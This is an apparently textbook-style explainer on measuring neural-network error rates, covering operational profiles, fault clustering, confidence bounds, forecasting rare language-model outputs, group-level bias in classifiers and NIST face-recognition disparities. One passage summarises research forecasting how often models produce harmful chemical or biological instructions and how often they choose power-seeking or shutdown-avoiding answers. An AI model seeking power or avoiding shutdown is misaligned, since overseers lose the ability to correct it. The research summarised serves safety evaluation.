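Finding 300 errors shows that a network can go wrong, but not how often it will do so in use. The number of errors found depends partly on how the tester chose the inputs. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) ranks test inputs by signs that the network might get them wrong, such as an uncertain prediction. In one result, the top 20% of the inputs contained 80% of those that revealed an error. If a network with this pattern gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, it errs on 80 of the 200 top-ranked inputs and on 20 of the other 800. A tester could then report an error rate of 40% from the top-ranked inputs, 2.5% from the others or 10% from the full set.

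*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which searches for errors, from assessment testing, which estimates how often they occur. To get this estimate from an error count, a tester has to correct for repetition, frequency and sample size. The result is an error rate, not a failure rate, because not every error leads to a failure.

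### Many errors, fewer faults

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, devised the procedure described earlier that counts clusters of similar errors as faults. They used VGG-16, a standard image network, to extract 512 visual features from each mispredicted image, then added one number for the true class and one for the predicted class. They grouped the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and leaves out isolated images.

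The paper's 2021 preprint gives the results for six combinations of network and dataset:

| Task | Network | Errors on training images | Errors on test images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 |
| Clothing | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 141 |
| Animals and vehicles | 12-layer ConvNet | 1,173 | 1,707 | 187 |
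| Animals and vehicles | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 177 |
| House numbers | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 147 |

There are between 15 and 109 errors per cluster. The ConvNet made the fewest errors in total but has the most clusters, so ranking networks by errors can give a very different order from ranking them by estimated faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues discarded the 3% to 9% of each network's test errors that fitted no cluster. Some of these isolated errors may have separate causes, which is one reason to treat the number of clusters as a minimum.

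To check whether a cluster corresponds to a fault, they tried to repair one cluster at a time. They added 85% of its images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters of each of the two networks for animals and vehicles. The original networks had scored zero on all these images, since the clusters contain only mistakes. After retraining, accuracy on the held-out images averaged 66.64% for the ConvNet and 69% for ResNet20. On the clusters they hadn't added, it averaged 27.74% and 29.80% respectively.

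The gap of about 39 points is good evidence that errors within a cluster have something in common. The gain on the other clusters may have more than one cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault partly repairs related ones, and any retrained network would probably also get some of these images right, because the researchers chose images that the original network got wrong. Retraining without any added images would have shown how large this second effect is. The smaller clusters, which make up most of the total, remain unchecked.

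With faults to count, Aghababaeyan and colleagues could ask which property of a test set goes with finding more of them. Their best candidate was geometric diversity, which depends only on the images and not on the network under test. If V is a table with one row of VGG-16 features for each image in the set S, then

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ).

This is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image is more like the first, with the features (0.8, 0.6), the diversity drops to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Two identical images have a diversity of zero.

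They drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of the six combinations in the table. For each measure, this gave 30 correlations with the number of faults the sets exposed. None of the images had been altered, so the errors occurred without an attacker.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
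| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

The coverage criteria correlated significantly with the number of faults exposed in 18 of 210 cases, where chance alone would produce about five. Diversity correlated significantly in every case, but the correlation was moderate. For the two digit-recognition networks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.39, so a more diverse test set often exposes fewer faults than a less diverse one.

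The comparison may also favor diversity, because VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and most of what makes a cluster. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether varied sets simply cover more clusters of any kind, including clusters of images that the network gets right. They found no significant positive correlation between the two kinds of cluster. This makes the result more credible, but the shared features are still a reason for caution, as is the networks' accuracy of only 83–88%.

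Merging repeated errors helps a developer count the problems to fix, but that count doesn't help predict how often users will encounter an error, because one fault may affect a single image in a million while another may affect every image taken at night.

### Weighting errors by use

An operational profile specifies how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Software engineers used such profiles long before neural networks became common. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write Op(x) for the probability that x is the next input. The risk defined earlier, meaning the probability of an error on the next input, is then

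λ = Σ e(x) · Op(x),

or the corresponding integral when the inputs are continuous. Nobody can list every possible photograph, so in practice a tester divides the inputs into kinds. If Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in kind i, and λᵢ is the error rate within that kind, then

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

Suppose that a developer tests a network on 9,000 images taken by day and 1,000 taken at night, and that 40% of its actual use will be at night:

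| | Images | Errors | Error rate | Share of test set | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Night | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 10% | 40% |

The test set has 59 errors in 10,000 images, a rate of 0.59%. In use, the expected rate is

0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%.

That is 3.5 times as high, although the network and the 59 errors are the same. Over a million uses, it means 20,600 errors instead of 5,900. Someone who uses the network only at night will get an error on one image in twenty, which the average does not show. An average can also hide unequal rates between groups of people, which the next section covers.

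The calculation assumes that the night images in the test resemble those the network receives in use. If the developer photographed lit city streets and customers drive on dark country roads, the 5% error rate at night may be far too low. The test also contains only 1,000 night images, so sampling error alone could put the true night rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and therefore the overall rate between 1.5% and 2.6%.

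Test sets often fail to match the profile because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers usually collect balanced data. They want the network to do well on every category and may not yet know how people will use it. Estimating the profile is easier than labelling more tests, since it requires only unlabelled inputs, which can come from sources such as earlier products or simulations. The profile can change after release, so Zhao and colleagues suggest tracking it while the system runs.

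The same weighting lets a tester search for errors without biasing the estimate. Suppose a tester labels 40 of the 200 top-ranked inputs in the opening example and 40 of the other 800, and finds 16 errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw rate is 17 out of 80, or 21%. Weighting each group by its true size gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues cite a sampling method by Guerriero and colleagues that is designed to expose many errors while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased.

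An attacker invalidates the profile, so a rate based on ordinary use predicts errors only when there is no attacker. Someone who has found one image that the network gets wrong can submit it every time, and the error rate on that person's inputs is then 100%, whatever λ is.

### What error-free tests can rule out

A network may also pass every test. Assume that its error probability in use is λ and that the tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile. The probability that all n outputs are right is

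(1 − λ)ⁿ.

To find the largest λ that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 5%:

1. (1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − λ) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.
3. For small λ, ln(1 − λ) is very close to −λ, so λ ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

A network with an error rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing n tests without an error. After 10,000 error-free tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so the network could still make up to about 300 errors in a million uses. It would take three million error-free tests to show with the same confidence that it makes no more than one error in a million. Retraining changes the network, so earlier results no longer count towards the total.

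Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that successive inputs are independent, but frames from a moving car's camera are not. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes, and each shows nearly the same road, weather and traffic as the one before. If the network handles one frame correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second test adds little evidence. If the 10,000 frames come from 50 different scenes, and the network is either right or wrong throughout each scene, the tester has only 50 independent tests, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.03%.

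The same dependence makes errors occur in bursts. A network in a car with an average error rate of 0.03% may make occasional single errors, or it may make none for hours and then get 300 frames in a row wrong in fog.

### Combining robustness with the profile

Testing millions of independent labelled inputs is seldom possible. Zhao and colleagues therefore test many small variations around the inputs that they already have, and combine the results with the profile. Their method works as follows:

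1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Make each cell smaller than the distance that separates examples with different labels, so that every input in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate from the available data how probable it is that the next input will fall in each cell.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and calculate the share that the network gets wrong.
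4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results, as in the formula for λ.

If the labelled examples in a cell agree, their label serves as the oracle. If they disagree, Zhao and colleagues cautiously assign the cell an error rate of 100%. If a cell contains no examples, they take a vote among the network's own predictions to determine the right answer. Like a consistency test, this vote misses errors that the network makes consistently, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

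They tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square and on two image datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average over cells | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Animals and vehicles | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

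In the main example, most errors occur near the boundary between the two classes, which is also where most inputs fall. Weighting by the profile therefore raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. For the digits, weighting lowers the estimate, because the most heavily weighted cells have fewer errors than the average cell.

The published upper confidence limit for the main example, 0.4899%, looks far too low. Zhao and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004, and their formula adds 1.96 times its square root, which would put the limit at about 0.88%. The published limit fits the formula only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation.

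The image results are rougher. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers and then examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the animals and vehicles. At the reported speeds, examining these cells took about 20 and 43 hours of computing, respectively. They give no confidence limits for the image results.

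Zhao and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread evenly within a small region, though they recognize that real variations, such as changes in lighting, don't follow that pattern. The 23.44% figure for animals and vehicles therefore reflects errors under small random changes to the pixels, and a network in ordinary use might err much less often. The researchers call their solutions preliminary. Their work is more useful as a list of what an assessment requires: a profile, an oracle, a realistic model of local variation and a way to sample rare errors.

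Dong and colleagues extended the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They start from a safety target for the whole vehicle and use fault trees, which trace a dangerous event back to combinations of causes, to work out the maximum error rate allowed for the network. They can then compare an estimate of λ with this maximum.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

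OpenAI's "deployment simulation" applies something like an operational profile to language models. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it estimates how common a behavior is under prompts that resemble real use, but has trouble measuring rare behaviors. A model that answers a billion queries can produce many outputs of a kind that never appeared in a test of a thousand queries.

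Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such outputs before any of them appear. They used each query's probability p of producing the unwanted output, which is informative even when a single answer per query shows nothing wrong. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
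3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the highest score among n queries, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, which means it was multiplied by 0.75. If the line stays straight, it is multiplied by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. For one query in 10,000 it is 2.25, so p is about 0.0056, and for one in 100,000 it is about 1.69, so p is about 0.02.

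Most of the experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

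| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output in n queries (from 1,000 tests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. The figure was 86% for forecasts about 90,000 queries based on 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

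These requests come from people who want harmful information. Jones and colleagues also studied a case without a hostile user. They gave a model 100,000 ordinary system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest p was off by 0.05 on average, and the baseline by 0.12. On questions where no evaluation prompt had raised p above 0.5, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the forecast's advantage over the baseline was smaller where a forecast would be most useful.

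The forecast requires an estimate of p for every query, which takes many samples when p is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples by drawing them from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original and 0.1 in the copy, 500 samples from the copy will contain about 50 such answers. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

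Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per query can miss failures. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely output, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a query without any intent to attack could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They report that their estimates can predict average and worst-case risk on untested queries.

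Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less favorable results when they applied the forecast by Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked "toxic". They forecast the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast score was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

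Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the shape of the tail, the pattern of the highest scores. The forecast is too low when the scores rise faster than a straight line, or when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a bad answer, an evaluation with a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. A small evaluation set can miss these prompts even if evaluation and use draw on the same distribution of queries, as Jones and colleagues assumed. They didn't test what happens when the distribution shifts.

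No forecasting formula can fix this if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. In two constructed tasks, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3.

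## Errors that affect a whole class or group

Even an error rate weighted by use is an average, and an average can hide a group for which the network does badly. Take again the network that mislabels 300 of 10,000 pictures and so has an accuracy of 97%, and suppose that the pictures fall into ten classes of 1,000. If 150 of the mistakes are on pictures of birds, then

error rate for birds = 150/1,000 = 15%,
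error rate for the other nine classes = 150/9,000 ≈ 1.7%.

No single one of the 300 mistakes shows that the network is worse at birds, so somebody has to sort them by class to see the pattern. If the errors fell on the classes at random, each class would have about 30, with a standard deviation of about five. A class could easily have 36 errors by chance, but not 150.

A group-level error is a pattern of this kind among instance-wise errors. Tian defines it as weak performance at telling certain classes apart, or inconsistent performance across classes. Tian and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2020 together with a testing tool called DeepInspect, divide group-level errors into two types:

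- A *confusion error* means that the network has trouble telling one class from another, such as a cello from a violin.
- A *bias error* means that the network treats two related groups differently, for example by mistaking men for women more often than the reverse in pictures of people shopping.

To measure confusion between classes x and y, they average the mistakes in both directions:

conf(x, y) = ½ [P(x | y) + P(y | x)],

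where P(x | y) is the share of pictures of y that the network labels x. If it labels 120 of the 1,000 birds "airplane" and 20 of 1,000 airplanes "bird", the confusion score is (12% + 2%)/2 = 7%. Some networks list every object in a picture, and for these a mistake means reporting two objects when only one is there, such as a keyboard and a mouse when the desk has no mouse.

Bias involves a third class z. It is the difference between two confusion scores,

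|conf(x, z) − conf(y, z)|,

averaged over all the other classes z. If the network's confusion score for cats and airplanes is 0.5%, birds and cats differ by 6.5 percentage points with respect to airplanes.

Tian and colleagues count a pair of classes as confused, or as biased, if its confusion or bias score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has 80 classes and therefore 3,160 pairs, of which 178 counted as confused. The cutoff depends on the network's own scores, so if a better network had exactly half the confusion score for every pair, the same 178 pairs would still count as errors.

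### How DeepInspect finds the pairs

DeepInspect looks for such pairs without any labels. Tian and colleagues have in mind a customer who receives a finished network, can see the outputs of its neurons, and has only unlabelled pictures to test it on. The tool works in four steps:

1. It runs the pictures through the network and sorts them by the label that the network gives.
2. For each class C and each neuron N, it calculates P(N | C), the share of pictures in that class for which the neuron's output exceeds a threshold of 0.5.
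3. It treats these shares as a list of coordinates for the class, and calculates the distance between every two classes: Δ(a, b) = √ Σ [P(N | a) − P(N | b)]², summed over all neurons.
4. It reports a pair as a likely confusion error if the distance is more than one standard deviation below the average.

In an invented example, a network has two neurons. Pictures labelled "cat" activate them 80% and 30% of the time, "dog" 70% and 40%, and "truck" 10% and 90%. The distance between cat and dog is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, and between cat and truck it is √(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.92. DeepInspect would flag cat and dog as classes the network may confuse.

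The bias score for classes a and b compares their distances from a third class c:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / [Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b)].

The score is 0 if a and b are equally far from c, and approaches 1 if one is much closer. DeepInspect averages it over the other classes, leaving out any that are far from both a and b. In one network trained on pictures of activities, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled a man holding a baby as a woman. A network trained on COCO linked skiing, snowboarding and surfing with men and mislabelled women doing these sports.

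The formula works for any three classes, however, and a high score does not necessarily mean bias in the everyday sense. In ImageNet, one of the highest scores was for Eskimo dogs and rapeseed with respect to Siberian huskies. As one would expect, the network sometimes mistakes one breed of sled dog for the other but not for a field crop. The definition of a bias error requires the two groups to be related, but the formula for the score omits this requirement.

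Tian and colleagues tested DeepInspect on eight networks. The table gives its precision, the share of reported pairs that were confused or biased according to the network's measured mistakes. The last row is the average of the five above it.

| Dataset | Confusion, top 1% of pairs | Confusion, standard cutoff | Bias, top 1% of pairs | Bias, standard cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 100% | 35% | 75% | 47% |
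| COCO with gender labels | 100% | 33% | 52% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 80% | 26% | 58% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 21% | 5% | 65% | 35% |
| imSitu (activities) | 62% | 45% | 84% | 57% |
| Average | 72.6% | 29% | 66.8% | 43% |

The published averages, 72.6% for confusion and 66.8% for bias, apply only to the most suspicious 1% of pairs. They also leave out three of the eight networks, which have ten classes each and so only 45 pairs. A tester who checks only the top 1% will miss most of the errors. On COCO, all 31 pairs in the top 1% were real confusions, but there were 178 in total. The standard cutoff found 138 of the 178, along with 256 false alarms. Its precision was still about six times that of choosing pairs at random.

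The method worked worst for confusion errors on ImageNet, where 4,014 of the 73,971 pairs it reported were correct. A simpler method, which compares the network's last-layer weights for each class, had higher precision there in the top 1% (32% against 21%).

The three omitted networks had been trained to withstand small adversarial changes. DeepInspect still flagged the same pairs in all three: cat and dog, bird and deer, automobile and truck. Making a network harder to attack therefore doesn't necessarily remove its group-level errors.

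A developer who knows which classes a network confuses can retrain it with pictures that show those classes separately. Tian and colleagues downloaded 105 pictures, each showing an object from one of the most confused pairs without the other, and retrained the COCO network with them. The confusion score fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for baseball bats and gloves, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerators and ovens. They call these results preliminary. In a thesis, Tian also describes five methods that give extra weight to the confused classes during or after training, and warns that moving the boundary between two classes can come at the expense of other classes.

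### The claim about real-world errors

Tian and colleagues identified the two types from public reports. They wrote that many reported errors in popular image classifiers occur because the network confuses one class with another or is biased towards some classes. In the thesis, Tian put the causal link more weakly and added that no attacker was involved, writing that group-level errors are "related to many real-world notorious errors without malicious attackers". Both statements are about group-level errors in image classifiers, not instance-wise errors in general.

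The evidence is a table of six cases, which appears in both works:

| Case | Date | Type | What happened | Product or research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla tag | 2015 | Confusion | Google's photo application tagged Black people as gorillas | Deployed product |
| Elephant in the room | 2018 | Confusion | Replacing part of a picture with a picture of another object led to wrong labels | Research finding |
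| Skier and mountain | 2018 | Confusion | Google's photo application confused a skier with a mountain | Deployed product |
| Nikon camera | 2010 | Bias | A camera's blink detection favored white faces | Deployed product |
| Men also like shopping | 2017 | Bias | Networks associated shopping, cooking and washing with women | Research finding |
| Gender Shades | 2018 | Bias | Services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often | Researchers' test of deployed products |

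Two of the six cases fit the claim poorly. In the elephant case, researchers altered the pictures on purpose, though not maliciously, so the errors didn't arise in ordinary use. The Nikon camera dates from 2010, before deep networks became the usual way to recognize images, so it may not have used one.

The table also can't show what share of real-world errors are group-level. Tian and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate errors across a class, and didn't count the reports that lacked such a pattern. Estimating that share would require classifying all the reports from some source, or a random sample of them.

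The type of error can be unclear even for a single report. Tian and colleagues first cite a skier mistaken for part of a mountain as an error on an individual image, then list the confusion of skier and mountain as a group-level error. One photograph can establish only the individual error. To establish the group-level error, a tester would have to find, across many photographs of skiers and mountains, that the network mixes them up more often than it does other pairs.

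The table lists the gorilla tag as confusion between two classes, but Tian and colleagues also use dark-skinned people as an example of a group that a network is more likely to misclassify, which would make the tag a bias error. The tag can be both, and a developer might need to test for both.

Still, a publicly reported mistake is more likely to belong to a pattern than one might guess from the size of the group. In the opening example, birds make up 10% of the pictures but half of the 300 errors, so if a newspaper reported one of those errors at random, there would be a 50% chance that it involved a bird. This is a reason to look for a pattern behind a reported error, though it doesn't prove that there is one.

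### Face recognition

Studies that measure error rates for whole groups give stronger evidence of group-level errors than single news stories do. *Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru, was early and influential, but it tested 2018 versions of services that judge gender from a face. The most detailed current figures are for face recognition (deciding whether two photographs show the same person) and come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests algorithms submitted by developers. In a large 2019 study, NIST found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups.

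These algorithms use a deep neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then calculate a similarity score for two faces. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the faces as the same person. In a false positive, the system matches photographs of two different people, and in a false negative, or miss, it fails to match two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses. A system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph.

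In a June talk titled *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) presented one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. The threshold was meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. When the algorithm compared different men from the same region, the rate was 1 in 24,000 for Eastern Europe and about 15 times as high, 1 in 1,550, for West Africa.

Searching a database makes false matches more likely, because the system compares the face with every entry. If each comparison has a false match rate m and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N entries is

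1 − (1 − m)ᴺ.

With 1,000 entries from the same group as the person in the photograph, the formula gives 4% for the Eastern European rate and 48% for the West African one. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarizes the agency's results, the formula doesn't apply to some search algorithms because they don't work as a series of separate comparisons.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test of searches against a database of about 350,000 people from four regions of birth. To measure false positives, NIST searches for people who are not in the database and counts how often the algorithm still returns a match. In the results NIST highlights, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women.

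Part of this difference comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A group with more entries offers more chances of a false match. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of women from the same region, a rough correction gives

East Asian women: 200 × 27,994/94,115 ≈ 60,
West African women: 19 × 27,994/10,675 ≈ 50.

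On this estimate, the algorithm has similar difficulty with both groups, and most of the gap between 200 and 19 comes from the size of the groups in the database. NIST warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases. In his talk, Grother also reports that searches of this kind had a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, against about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

The two types of mistake also have different causes. According to NIST, false positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups than in others. One possible reason is that the training data contained too few faces from those groups. Misses depend much more on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs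 very tall or short people at an angle. A better camera may therefore make miss rates more equal across groups without changing the false positive rates.

Age also affects error rates. Grother reported a test of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm with a database of 1.6 million people. When the database photograph showed a young teenager and the search photograph was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and except among the teenagers, men were easier to recognize than women.

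These differences can occur without an attacker. A false match of one East Asian woman is an instance-wise error, and only comparing rates across groups shows that it belongs to a pattern. The harm depends on how people use the result and can include wrongful arrest.

### Searching for groups that have no label

NIST can compare groups because it knows each person's sex and country of birth. DeepInspect compares only the classes that the network has learned. Tian and colleagues point out that if every picture of a cow is labelled only "cow", the tool can't test whether the network does worse on black cows than on brown ones. A medical dataset may likewise record a patient's disease but not their skin tone.

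A slice is a group of inputs with something in common, and *slice discovery*, or *slice finding*, is the search for slices on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses the idea to find detailed differences between two language models, explains that early methods relied on recorded information about each input, so they could find a weak group only if somebody had already recorded the property that defined it.

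Later methods look for groups in the network's own representation of the inputs. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several. GEORGE clusters the inputs within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions where the network performs badly. Domino uses CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to group similar mistakes and describe them in words. Konforti and colleagues object that these descriptions come from a different network, which may have its own biases, and may not reflect why the tested network failed.

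Their method, CB-SLICE, requires a special type of network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "medium size", and then chooses a label from the concepts alone. If the label is wrong, the tester can see which concepts led to it. CB-SLICE proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the inputs that the network got wrong and calculates how strongly each concept affects the answer.
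2. It keeps the most influential concepts for each class and groups the mistakes by the network's confidence in those concepts. The grouping favors mistakes that share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that would do most to move an input out of the group if somebody changed them.

The influence of concept i in the first step is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D₀ + ĉᵢ · D₁,

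where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. D₀ and D₁ measure how far the probabilities of the labels shift when the tester sets the concept to absent or present. With ĉᵢ = 0.8, D₀ = 0.5 and D₁ = 0.05, the influence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak groups. They matched each known group with the most similar group that a method had found, took the ten most typical images in the latter, and counted how many belonged to the known group. These are the average shares for one way of training the network:

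| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 78% | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| CelebA (faces) | 92% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82% | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% |
| MNIST-Sum (sums of two digits) | 95% | 44% | 17% | 50% | 5% |

CB-SLICE did best on three datasets and about as well as GEORGE on the fourth. But the researchers already knew which groups to expect, and in MNIST-Sum they had created the problem by coloring 90% of the pairs of ones red so that the network would fail on the rest. The test therefore measures how well a method recovers known groups. Unexpected groups are harder to judge, such as one in which the network often read a 3 on the right-hand side as a 2.

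The concepts can also correct a mistaken explanation. In one group of mistakes in Waterbirds, the network labelled land birds as water birds and had wrongly judged them to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds described as medium-sized in the data were water birds. Water in the background is the more obvious explanation, but the network labelled about 80% of land birds on water correctly. A developer who changed only the backgrounds might therefore leave these errors in place.

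The method needs a reliable list of concepts for every training image, which many datasets lack. Like the clustering that Aghababaeyan and colleagues used to estimate the number of faults, it starts from the errors alone. A cluster of 50 errors might come from a group of 60 inputs or 6,000. Only the error rate for the whole group can show whether the network does unusually badly on it, so the tester also has to find the inputs of the same kind that the network got right.

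A search that examines many groups will also find some that have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a network has a 3% chance of error on every input, so it has no weak groups. Among 1,000 random groups of 50 inputs, about 17 will still have an error rate of 10% or more. A tester should therefore check a suspicious group on new data. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a statistical check into the search and applies it to networks that locate objects in a picture, where a weak group might depend on how the objects are arranged.

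People can help decide what belongs in a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a suspected weak group, and a classifier learns from the answers. In recognizing toxic text, choosing the examples the classifier was least certain about gave accuracy comparable to training on the full set. *CASPER* (2026) uses such groups, called slices, to decide which tests to run first after a developer changes a system built on a language model. After such a change, results could improve for one group of users and worsen for another while the average stays the same.

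## How a wrong output becomes an accident or a harm

A wrong output, such as a false face match or a wrong steering angle, does damage only when a person or machine acts on it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the events between the use of an AI system and the resulting damage the "chain of harm". She studied more than 200 reported incidents and found that unintended harm arises in three ways. The system itself may fail, through an error, a malfunction or bias. The people who are supposed to supervise it may fail along with it. Or the system may do harm because of the setting in which somebody uses it. More than one of these can contribute to the same incident, so a record of a wrong output doesn't establish what caused the harm.

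### From recorded images to driving

A tester can check a steering network by running it on a recorded drive and comparing its steering angles with the correct ones, as DeepTest does, or by letting it steer, usually in a simulator. When the network steers, each output moves the car and so changes the next image, whereas the frames in a recording are fixed.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v with its front wheels turned too far to one side by a small angle δ, in radians. After time t it has moved sideways by about

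y = v²δt² / (2L).

With L = 2.7 m, v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a constant error of half a degree, the car is 1.5 m off course after two seconds. If the error switches between half a degree left and half a degree right at every frame, 20 times a second, the car is only about 4 cm off course after two seconds, even though the average size of the error is the same. The formula assumes that nothing corrects the drift, but a good network would correct it once the images changed.

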